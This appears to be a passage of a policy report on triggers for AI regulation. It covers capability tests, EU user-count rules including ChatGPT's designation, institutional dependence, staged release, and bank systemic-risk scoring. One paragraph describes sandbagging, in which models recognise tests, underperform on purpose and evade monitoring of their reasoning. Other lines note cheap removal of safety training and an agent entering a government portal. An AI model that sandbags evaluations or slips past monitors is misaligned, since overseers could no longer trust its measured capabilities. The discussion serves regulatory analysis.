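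OpenAI's tracked abilities do not cover overloaded courts, false references or lost expertise because of the criteria it uses to select risks. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. A court backlog grows over months, and a legislature can eventually appoint more judges. An agency loses its experts over years and can train new ones at some cost. These harms would fail the last criterion even if they did more damage to public life than a cyberattack.

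A sensible reason for such a criterion is that people can often respond to slow harms. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that helps criminals commit fraud, where early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became very large. A bank can do this because it bears the losses and controls its own budget. A court can rarely hire judges without the legislature, so the assumption that victims will adapt is weakest for the institutions at issue here.

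### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion has become easier to measure than it was when OpenAI stopped tracking it. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. In the study, AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

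The donation results matter more for elections than the debate results, because giving away money costs people something, while they can easily tell a researcher that they have changed their minds and may change them back the next day. But donating differs from voting. A person can give a small sum to a cause they had never considered, while most voters already have a party and hear from the other side throughout a campaign. The comparison also does not show how many people would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot outside a study.

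Karnofsky's proposed test would measure cost. Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 volunteers before a referendum and have half of them talk to an AI. Afterwards 54 per cent of that group plan to vote yes, compared with 50 per cent of the others, so the AI has gained 4 votes for every 100 conversations. If each conversation costs $2, including the cost of finding someone willing to have it, a vote costs $50. A traditional campaign that spent $200 a vote would be four times as expensive.

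Even with 4,000 people, the result is imprecise. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 3.1 percentage points, so the true gain could be from 0.9 to 7.1 votes per 100 conversations. The cost per vote could therefore be as low as $28 or as high as $220, which is more than the traditional campaign pays. A regulator would need a much larger trial to be confident that the AI cost at most half as much per vote as the traditional campaign. The $2 cost per conversation could also be too low, because volunteers in a study have already agreed to listen and a campaign would have to find people who would.

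A persuasion threshold is possible, but it would cover only one way of damaging an election. An election can fail without proof that any votes changed, as Romania's did, and a model no better than a human at changing minds could still produce convincing fakes in large numbers.

### Measuring skill at hacking, and the problem of small samples

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well they can attack a simulated network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

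If a law had set the threshold at 50 per cent, the April version would have scored below it and the May version above it. But ten attempts are too few to support either conclusion. A regulator wants to know the true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over thousands of runs. A model with a true rate of 50 per cent would still succeed three times or fewer in about 17 per cent of ten-attempt tests.

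Statisticians express this uncertainty as a range. By the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 11 to 60 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 6 in 10, the range is about 31 to 83 per cent. The two ranges overlap a good deal, and both include 50 per cent. If the two versions were equally skilled and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version was probably better, but these two results are weak evidence of it.

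More attempts would narrow the range. If the April version had succeeded in 30 of 100, the range would have been about 22 to 40 per cent, clearly below the pass mark. But each attempt takes computing power and staff time, and someone has to decide who would fund the extra 90.

One solution is to apply OpenAI's principle and treat a model as dangerous unless the top of its range is below the pass mark. Under that rule, the April version would have needed an independent check because its range reached 60 per cent. In a ten-attempt test, any model that succeeded at least twice would need an independent check. A model with a true success rate of only 20 per cent would be wrongly flagged about 62 per cent of the time in that test, but almost never in a test of 100 attempts. The developer of a harmless model would therefore have a good reason to pay for the longer test.

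A pass mark of 50 per cent is also hard to justify for hacking. An attacker who fails can often try again, and one success may be enough. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The danger is lower if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, but some agencies would miss even a successful attack, as the Medicare case showed.

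Suppose a regulator lowers the pass mark to a 5 per cent success rate. A model with exactly that true rate would fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so ten failures would be weak evidence that a model's rate was below the pass mark. The model would have to fail 59 times in a row before the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was below 5 per cent.

All of these calculations concern a single simulated network. Running the same attack a thousand times gives a very precise result for that network but almost no information about a land registry with different software. For a given budget, ten attempts on each of ten networks would usually be more informative than a hundred attempts on one.

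### Why a low score may be wrong

A larger sample corrects for luck but not for a badly run test. A model may fail to enter a network because the evaluators gave it too little time or awkward tools. An attacker with a month to spare might set the same model up properly and succeed. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, the testers should also try retraining it, because attackers could. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

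Capability tests are an awkward legal trigger because a high score can prove that a model has an ability, but a low score proves only that the evaluators did not find it. A developer who wants to avoid an independent check therefore has an incentive to test badly. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying the time, tools and expertise that a valid test requires, although they would have to keep updating these requirements.

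Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model does this in every attempt, a thousand attempts will give a precise but wrong result. In the low tier of OpenAI's scale for loss of control, a model can understand that it is in a test if prompted, and may underperform when told to. In the middle tier, it can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model with that ability could make the hacking tests above useless.

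OpenAI proposes responding to sandbagging by either finding a testing method that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored otherwise. The second option is more practical for a regulator, but it means relying on judgement again instead of measurement. If a model writes excellent security software and then fails an easy hacking test, an evaluator can reasonably suspect the result but can only guess how much higher the real score would have been.

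Even honest, well-run tests go out of date. Better supporting software can make an unchanged model more capable, and a developer may later connect the model to tools the evaluators never saw. OpenAI tests again when it significantly changes how a model is deployed, such as by letting customers retrain it. But if a model was below High, OpenAI usually requires no further measures for retrained or compressed versions unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of retrained models.

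Capability tests are least reliable for models that anyone can download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that testing the original model is little help in judging modified versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Others can also retrain a model for a new purpose or build it into an agent, and its developer may never know. Evaluators of downloadable models would therefore have to test the most dangerous version that somebody could cheaply make.

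Because dedicated tests are so laborious, OpenAI has suggested adding perplexity, a much simpler measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes common safety standards for the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the thresholds would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

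Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, so lower numbers mean better prediction. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and does not depend on an evaluator's skill at hacking. Companies would have to agree on which texts to use and how to divide them into pieces, since both affect the result.

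As a trigger for safeguards against harm to institutions, though, perplexity has much the same weakness as training compute. It is a proxy for general ability and isn't tied to a threat scenario. Two models could have the same perplexity after pretraining, and further training could then make one far better at hacking. A general measure makes more sense for OpenAI's proposal, which is about keeping control of very advanced systems.

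### Destabilisation is not a property of the model

A more basic objection is that even an accurate test measures only the model, while the risk of destabilisation also depends on the institution. Suppose the same AI agent breaks into two payment systems and damages their records. One operator restores everything from a backup within two hours. The other discovers that its backups have not worked since spring, and a tenth of payments fail for three days. Under the working definition, only the second system has lost its function. No test of the agent could have revealed the state of the backups.

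The objection is stronger for overload. Whether chatbots paralyse a court depends on its fees, its spare capacity, its judges' power to dismiss duplicate claims, and how many people have a grievance. The model contributes the ability to write an acceptable complaint, which free assistants have had for years. Karnofsky concedes the general point when discussing biological weapons, writing that "No AI risk is only about AI". Tighter control of dangerous materials could make the same model much less of a threat.

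OpenAI accepts a version of the objection for manipulation, which is why it prefers monitoring after release. Monitoring shows how people actually use a model, which a test cannot do. But it begins only when the harm may already have started, and an election campaign can be over within weeks. It also covers only use on the developer's own servers, so it is of little use for a model that people have downloaded. If legislators relied on monitoring alone, developers would not have to check for this risk before deployment.

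The best reply to the objection is that an ability can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient. A model that cannot break into a well-defended registry will not disable one by hacking, even if the registry has poor backups. If the test is good, a regulator can therefore use a low score to set aside one danger without examining every institution in the country. After a high score, the regulator knows which danger to investigate further. This works for intrusion, and probably for AI powerful enough to help a small group seize power. It fails for overload, because nearly every current model already has the necessary ability, so the test would exclude almost none of them.

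Evaluators can also include parts of the institution in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network is only a small step in this direction, because it has no active defenders or defensive tools. A better simulation for a benefits agency would copy its software and permissions, include staff who watch for intruders, and continue after the attack to show how long recovery takes. Evaluators could then measure late payments and days of disruption, the quantities in the working definition. The main weakness of a simulation is that its builders leave out whatever they have not thought of, such as an untested backup.

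Karnofsky's proposal to attack consenting partners avoids part of that problem by using real computers. The attackers would work as security testers already do, reporting how they got in and leaving sensitive data alone. Agencies with the weakest defences may be the least willing to take part, so a regulator might have to choose the partners itself or require a random sample of agencies to cooperate.

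A field trial may be the most convincing test of a system that an institution uses itself. An agency with 40 offices could give new claims software to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare late payments and successful appeals between the two groups after three months. It could then switch the software off for a day in each of the 20 and see how many claims the staff decide without it. A serious fault in the software would delay payments only in the offices using it.

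A field trial is a small deployment, so the software would need at least a basic test first. Researchers also can't hold a trial election with a real transfer of power. Some harms appear only at full scale or after a long time. In a trial, twenty offices using the software could send their difficult cases to colleagues in the twenty offices without it, but they couldn't do this once the whole agency used it. Staff who have worked with the software for three months still remember how to decide a claim without it, so a short trial wouldn't show whether they lose that skill over time.

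## Reach and dependence as triggers

A field trial in 20 offices cannot show what would happen if a whole country relied on the software. Bommasani and colleagues suggested using impact as a trigger for laws against large-scale disruption. The usual measure of impact is reach, the number of people or organisations that use a system or are affected by it. The EU already regulates online services by reach, and in August 2026 it applied that rule to ChatGPT. But an institution can depend heavily on a system with very few users, so a law about institutions also needs a measure of dependence.

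### Four meanings of scale

People who call an AI system "large-scale" may be thinking of any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Who could count it | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The company that runs the service | People whom the system affects but who never use it |
| Organisations that build on the system | The developer, for its direct customers | The customers of those customers |
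| Share of one institution's decisions | The institution, from its own records | Whether staff could take over |
| Copies acting at once | Whoever runs the computers | What each copy has permission to do |

Measures of reach and dependence can differ greatly for the same system. If 20 officials use an AI system to decide benefit claims for 3 million people, the system has 20 users and one customer, but it may handle 90 per cent of the agency's decisions. A person who runs a thousand AI agents to file lawsuits is a single user, but the court receives as many filings as a thousand people could send.

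Users are easiest to count because companies already track them for billing and advertising. Organisations are harder to count because a developer may know which software firms pay for access to its model but not that one of them sells to a tax office.

### Counting 45 million users

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must adjust this threshold if the population grows or shrinks by 5 per cent. A threshold tied to population is easier to keep up to date than a fixed number of FLOP.

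Companies count their own users and publish a six-month average at least twice a year. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) gives non-binding guidance on counting. On a shopping site, anyone who sees a listing counts, even without an account or a purchase. On a search engine, people count only if they submit a query and see results. Companies should avoid counting someone twice for using both a phone and a laptop, but they may not track people to do this. They may leave out bots if they can identify them.

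Companies and regulators can count users very differently under these rules. The online shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and the Act treats it as a platform only for the outside sellers' goods. Zalando claimed about 30 million users, based on those sellers' sales. The Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million users because Zalando could not identify which of them had seen an outside seller's listing. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, accepted the higher figure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

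Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* explains that the court was not concerned about overestimates, because designation depends on crossing a threshold, not on the exact number, but considered underestimates contrary to the purpose of the Act. However, an overestimate is harmless only if the true figure is also above the threshold, and Zalando's two figures were on opposite sides of it. The court's approach would be harder to defend if crossing the threshold meant paying millions for a check before deployment.

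The outcome for Stripchat, a pornographic video site, depended on one deduction from its user count. Its owner, Technius, removed duplicate visitors and then subtracted another 49 per cent for people who left after viewing one page, which gave about 31 million users. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission rejected the 49 per cent deduction because it decided that the visitor figure already excluded enough of these visits. It counted about 62 million users.

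The analytics firm that supplied the data later revised its method and estimated 37.3 million, below the threshold. The General Court still upheld the designation in October 2026 because it judged the decision on the information available when the Commission made it, as ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports. By then the Commission had ended the designation.

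The Commission could have set a binding method for counting users but has not. It instead used estimates from two outside firms to divide the cost of supervision among the largest services, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. The court allowed the outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have laid down the method in a delegated act. Garot reports that the Commission has appealed. Legislators who want a user threshold for AI could avoid some of this litigation by putting the counting method in the law.

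### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

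OpenAI has until January 2027 to carry out the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and meet its other additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Outside auditors will also examine ChatGPT every year.

The user figure covers only ChatGPT's search feature. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think this is unsettled. The Commission does not appear to have separated the functions, and OpenAI must assess "related systems", which might include the chat function. Whether the designation covers chat matters for courts, because a chatbot can draft a lawsuit without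 searching the web.

The designation also came long after ChatGPT search had become popular. It averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous report, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission was still considering whether to designate it in April 2026, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

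The Commission took ten months to designate a service that had reported well over twice the threshold number of users, and the additional duties will begin more than 14 months after that report. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest average as 185.6 million users, about two-fifths of the EU's population. Some of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine. A law written for AI could avoid that question, but it would still need to let regulators act before a service gains that many users.

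### Business users under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk even if the model is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include reach. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is another criterion, but it has no cut-off.

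A model does not automatically come under the duties when it passes 10,000 registered business users. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must make an overall assessment that includes the model's training data, autonomy and tools, and must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold.

A count of business users is better than a count of individuals for finding shared suppliers, because each business may pass a model's faults on to its own customers. But a florist counts the same as a tax authority. If the tax authorities of all 27 EU countries used a specialised model to decide assessments, and nobody else used it, the model would have only 27 business users.

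Annex XIII also gives no method for counting business users. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, explains how to count them in an annex, which Prighter also reproduces. Even with that method, Meta and the Commission went to court over Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. 24 Chasa's *Съдът на ЕС* reports that the Commission withdrew Marketplace's designation in 2025 because the service had too few business users, and that the General Court later annulled the original decision because the Commission had assessed the data wrongly.

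### Why shared dependence matters more than popularity

If five agencies use five unrelated AI systems, and each system fails in 1 per cent of weeks, the probability that all five fail in the same week is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is about once in 190 million years. If all five agencies use the same model, and that model causes nearly all the failures, the probability approaches 1 per cent, or about once every two years.

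Each agency loses one week in a hundred, whether the five share a model or use separate systems. With separate systems, at least one agency fails in about 4.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 1 per cent when they share a model. However, an agency that fails alone can borrow staff from the other four to recover, whereas when a shared model fails, all five agencies fail together and none has staff to lend.

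The multi-model failures that Hacker and colleagues describe limit the benefit of buying from different suppliers. If a tenth of each system's failures came from a cause that affected all five, all five agencies would fail together in about 0.1 per cent of weeks. That is a tenth as often as if they shared a single model, but ten million times as often as if they used systems that failed independently.

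Hacker and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but do not measure how often real models fail together. An evaluator could measure shared errors before deployment by giving two models the same 1,000 benefit claims. If each model decides 50 claims wrongly and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on two or three of the same claims. If both are wrong on 25, an agency that uses one model to check the other will miss about half of the first model's mistakes. The test would not detect every shared cause of failure, because two models with unrelated errors may still run in the same data centre and stop when it loses power.

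Concentration among suppliers can be hard to see. Two agencies may think they have bought competing products when both products use the same model. ChatGPT's user figures show how many people might read the same false answer, but not which models are inside public agencies' software. To find that out, a regulator would need a register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and suppliers would have to disclose the model behind each product.

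Using several systems also costs more, because a government with five has to pay for five sets of checks and repair five sets of faults. If one well-maintained model failed in only 0.1 per cent of weeks, sharing it would cut each agency's lost time by nine-tenths, but all five agencies would lose it at the same time about once in 19 years. A government could reasonably prefer the shared model if its agencies could keep paying people for a week without it.

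### Measuring dependence

Banking regulators already score how connected a bank is and how easily others could replace it. Three measures would give similar information about an AI system inside a public institution.

| Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Records of the decisions that the system made or recommended, and how often staff changed them | A high share may be harmless if staff can take over |
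| Time to switch | Contract notice periods, time to buy and install a replacement, and whether the institution can move its records | The replacement may use the same model |
| Ability to work without the system | The number and quality of decisions that staff make while it is off | A short, planned test may make the institution look better prepared than it is |

The share of decisions is the simplest, but it can be misleading on its own. Consider two agencies that each receive 10,000 claims a week and let AI decide 80 per cent of them. At the first, staff could decide 4,000 claims a week without the system, and a replacement would take 12 weeks. At the second, staff could decide 9,000, and a replacement would take two weeks. The backlog after a failure would be:

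backlog = (weekly claims − weekly claims staff can decide alone) × weeks to switch

The first agency would have 72,000 undecided claims and the second 2,000. Under the working definition's illustrative cut-offs (20 per cent of payments late for a month), only the first would lose its function. A rule based on the share of decisions would treat the two agencies as equally dependent.

Agencies could also understate the share of decisions made by software by having an official sign every recommendation and then reporting that people make all the decisions. Officials might change only one recommendation in 500, either because the software is excellent or because nobody reads its recommendations. An examiner could find out which by inserting some obviously wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

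Any estimate of the time needed to switch is partly a guess, since few institutions will have replaced such a system before. An examiner can improve the estimate by asking the agency to move a sample of its records to a competing product. The examiner should also ask how many other institutions plan to use the same replacement. If 12 agencies lose their software on the same day, a supplier with enough staff for two installations a month will need six months to reach them all.

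Switching the system off for a day gives a first estimate of how well staff can work without it, but they may postpone the hard cases until it returns. An agency could instead have staff process a random tenth of its claims without the software for a month and measure their hours and errors. This would also give staff practice. Operators of a payment system cannot safely switch it off even for a day, so they would have to rehearse on a copy.

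Before signing a contract, an agency can say what share of decisions it plans to hand over and how it would leave the supplier. The rest of the data can be collected only once the system is in use, so the agency would have to repeat the measurement, perhaps every year. Much of the duty would therefore fall on the institution instead of the developer.

### Releasing a system in stages

The main objection to reach as a trigger is that it becomes known only after release, when it is too late for a check before deployment. For example, the Commission began assessing ChatGPT after OpenAI had reported user numbers above the threshold, according to GDN Online.

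Legislators could solve part of this problem by requiring staged release, which would replace a forecast that the developer might slant with a limit it had to obey. The developer would name a maximum number of users, and examiners would check the system for use on that scale. Once it reached the maximum, the developer would have to stop accepting new users until the system passed another check.

The next check has to begin well before the service reaches its limit. ChatGPT search nearly tripled its EU users between the reports for March and September 2025. A service that triples every six months grows from 26 million users to 45 million in three months, so if the limit is 45 million and a check takes three months, examiners should start at 26 million.

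Larger deployment stages reveal rarer faults. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the first 10,000 decisions, but it will almost certainly appear within the first million.

Overload is different because the early stages may show no damage. Take the court that receives 10,000 cases a month and can decide 10,500. Suppose a new legal assistant would add 10,000 filings a month if everyone could use it. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users would add about 100 filings, which the court could handle without a backlog. Examiners who looked only at the backlog would then approve a release to 10 per cent, which would add about 1,000 filings, twice the court's spare capacity. They should instead measure the extra filings at each stage and calculate how many full release would add.

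Staging also has to cover new versions of existing products. A developer with 100 million users could give all of them a new model overnight without gaining any customers. Under staging, it would have to offer the new version to a small share of them first. The limit should count a model's users across all products that use it. Under the Digital Services Act, companies report users for each service separately, and a similar rule for AI would let a developer put one model into five apps and stay under the limit in each.

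If an AI system is used inside an institution, the stages of deployment could be based on how much the institution depends on it. A benefits agency might let new software decide 10 per cent of claims for six months, then 30 per cent, and test before each increase whether staff could still manage without the software.

Delay makes people wait for a better system that would benefit them, and a developer may lose customers to competitors in countries without such limits. Staged release also does not address systems that are dangerous even without customers, such as the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

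### Models whose users nobody counts

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot count most of their users. Download totals are a poor substitute, because a company may serve a million people from one download, while an automated program may download the same model a thousand times for one engineer. The criteria in Annex XIII count registered users, which leaves out people who get a copy from somebody else and never register with the developer.

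Staged release works badly for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after the model passes the checks at each stage. But those checks would show how the model behaves with the developer's safeguards in place, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

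Measuring dependence at the institution avoids part of this problem. A ministry can find out which models it runs, including free ones, and report them to a public register. If 30 agencies had adapted the same open-weight model to decide claims, the register would show it even if the developer did not know. The register would not show how many litigants, campaigners or criminals were using the model at home.

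Open-weight models can also make an institution less dependent on its supplier. An agency with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. But if researchers find a serious fault, the agency has to install the correction itself, which might take months if it has no technical staff. The developer of a hosted model can correct the fault for every customer at once.

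## How regulators identify banks that could bring down the financial system

Bank regulators face a problem very similar to the one in this report, because they protect a system of institutions. They watch most closely the firms whose failure would damage the rest. They measure a firm's place among other firms, which is closer to what a law on AI and institutions needs than most other safety thresholds, which measure a property of a product, such as its weight or toxicity. Bank regulators have tried a scoring formula, a plain size limit and case-by-case designation, and they now also designate technology companies that banks depend on.

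### The Basel scoring method

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the G20 countries, named its first group of global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* explains how the Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, scores banks for systemic importance. The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, those on the previous year's list of systemically important banks, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20 per cent of the score.

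| Category | What the indicators measure | Why it matters if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | Other banks cannot quickly take over its business |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Several countries must coordinate the rescue or closure |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | Losses pass along the contracts |
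| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume | Customers struggle to find the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | Winding the bank up takes longer and costs more |

The Committee scores each indicator as the bank's share of the sample total:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

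Scores are in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total for an indicator scores 300 on it. The Committee combines the indicator scores within each category, averages the five category scores and rounds the result. A bank that reaches 130 goes on the list.

Suppose a bank has 3 per cent of the sample's total for size, 2 per cent for interconnectedness, and 1 per cent for each of the other three categories. Its category scores are 300, 200, 100, 100 and 100, which average 160, so the rule covers it. To get off the list by reducing only its size score, the bank would have to cut its share of total exposures by more than half.

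The extra capital rises in steps, or "buckets". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets these as percentages of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count more heavily. The last column uses the list of 25 November 2026, as given in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

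| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

If the invented bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold another €5 billion of capital. Regulators keep the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. The steps also soften the effect of a single cut-off, because a bank that scores 131 faces a much lower extra capital requirement than one that scores 500.

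### What the score leaves out

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same business would score the same. This suits the purpose because supervisors have other rules for recklessness, and it means they don't have to predict which bank will fail next.

Shares have an advantage over fixed amounts, which go out of date, as thresholds based on the number of operations used to train AI models have. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has kept the cut-off and the bucket limits fixed since the end of 2012. But the scores would not reflect the world economy's greater exposure to those banks. Similarly, if every public agency in a country doubled its reliance on AI, each supplier's share might stay the same.

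Regulators average a bank's scores across several categories, so the total can understate the risk from a bank that dominates one service. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that one category, substitutability (how hard a bank's services would be to replace), was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments or custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. In a worked example in the 2019 version of the rules, an imaginary bank scores 837 points for substitutability. The cap reduces its total score from 350 to 283, and its extra capital requirement from 2 to 1.5 per cent.

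The formula would leave a bank off the list if it handled every payment in the sample but did nothing else. Payments make up a third of the substitutability category, so the bank would score 3,333 points there, which the cap would reduce to 500. Its total score would be 100. Supervisors could use their judgement to add the bank, but the Committee expects them to override the formula only rarely. A specialised AI supplier that no tax office could replace, but that was unimportant elsewhere, could be in the same position. A law that protects institutions should therefore not cap substitutability or average it with other categories.

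The process is also slow. Banks supply figures for the previous financial year and national authorities validate them, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Committee publishes more details on the 2025 assessment*. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in November 2026, but Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the new requirements take effect only in January 2028. That is about two years after the date of the underlying figures. A bank can shrink for a few days around year-end to lower its score, and in 2024 the Committee consulted on using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

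### Scoring an AI supplier

Suppose a regulator applies the same method to a company that sells AI systems to public bodies. The categories need new indicators. All the figures here are invented.

| Category | Possible indicator | Supplier's amount | Total for all suppliers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Annual sales to public bodies | €120 million | €4 billion | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Sales to public bodies abroad | €20 million | €1 billion | 200 |
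| Interconnectedness | Other companies' products that run on its model | 900 | Unknown | ? |
| Substitutability | Decisions that agencies could not make for a month without it | Unknown | Unknown | ? |
| Complexity | No agreed unit | ? | ? | ? |

Purchasing records and company accounts could supply the first two rows of the table. Nobody has counted the products built on each competing developer's model, and most agencies have never switched off their software to measure its substitutability. For complexity, an examiner could count the tools and permissions a system has, but a simple count would give permission to read a calendar the same weight as permission to stop a pension.

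If the three missing scores were zero, the supplier's total would be 100 and the rule would not cover it. If each were 100, the total would be 160, the same as the invented bank's. The supplier would reach the cut-off if its shares in the missing categories averaged about half a per cent, so whether the rule covers it depends on data that nobody collects.

The Committee's cut-off of 130 points is close to the score of an average large bank, because the average share in a sample of 75 banks is one seventy-fifth, or 133 points. If ten companies supplied all the AI used by governments, their average score would be 1,000 points, and a cut-off of 130 would probably cover nearly all of them. A regulator would have to choose a new number, with few past failures on which to base it.

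### The American size rule and Silicon Valley Bank

American regulators also use the Basel score, and the copy of the federal rule published by CustomsMobile has the same cut-off of 130. Congress also wanted stricter supervision of banks that are important to the United States but not worldwide, and it chose to identify them by size alone. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 applied tougher standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, so anyone could look up whether a bank was covered.

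Critics of the $50 billion rule argued that it treated regional lenders with simple businesses the same way as Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised the cut-off to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply individual standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened many of the requirements for banks in that range.

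Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers were mainly technology companies and their investors, and most of their deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

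Two days later the authorities used an emergency power, the "systemic risk exception", to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a smaller lender that had also failed. They judged that the failure of a bank below the size limit could endanger the system, because imposing the usual losses on uninsured depositors could set off runs at other banks.

The Basel score would have missed Silicon Valley Bank by a wider margin. If the sample's total exposures were €80 trillion, the figure in the Committee's hypothetical example, the bank would have scored about 25 points for size. It endangered other banks largely because they resembled it, with uninsured depositors and bonds that had lost value, and none of the five categories measures resemblance. An AI threshold with the same gap could miss suppliers that have small market shares but whose models fail together.

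People still dispute whether the higher threshold was to blame. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also concluded that the looser rules, and the less assertive supervision that came with them, had made it harder for supervisors to act. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced a stricter test of whether its cash and easily sold assets could cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen short of that test by about 9 per cent in December 2022 and about 17 per cent in February 2023.

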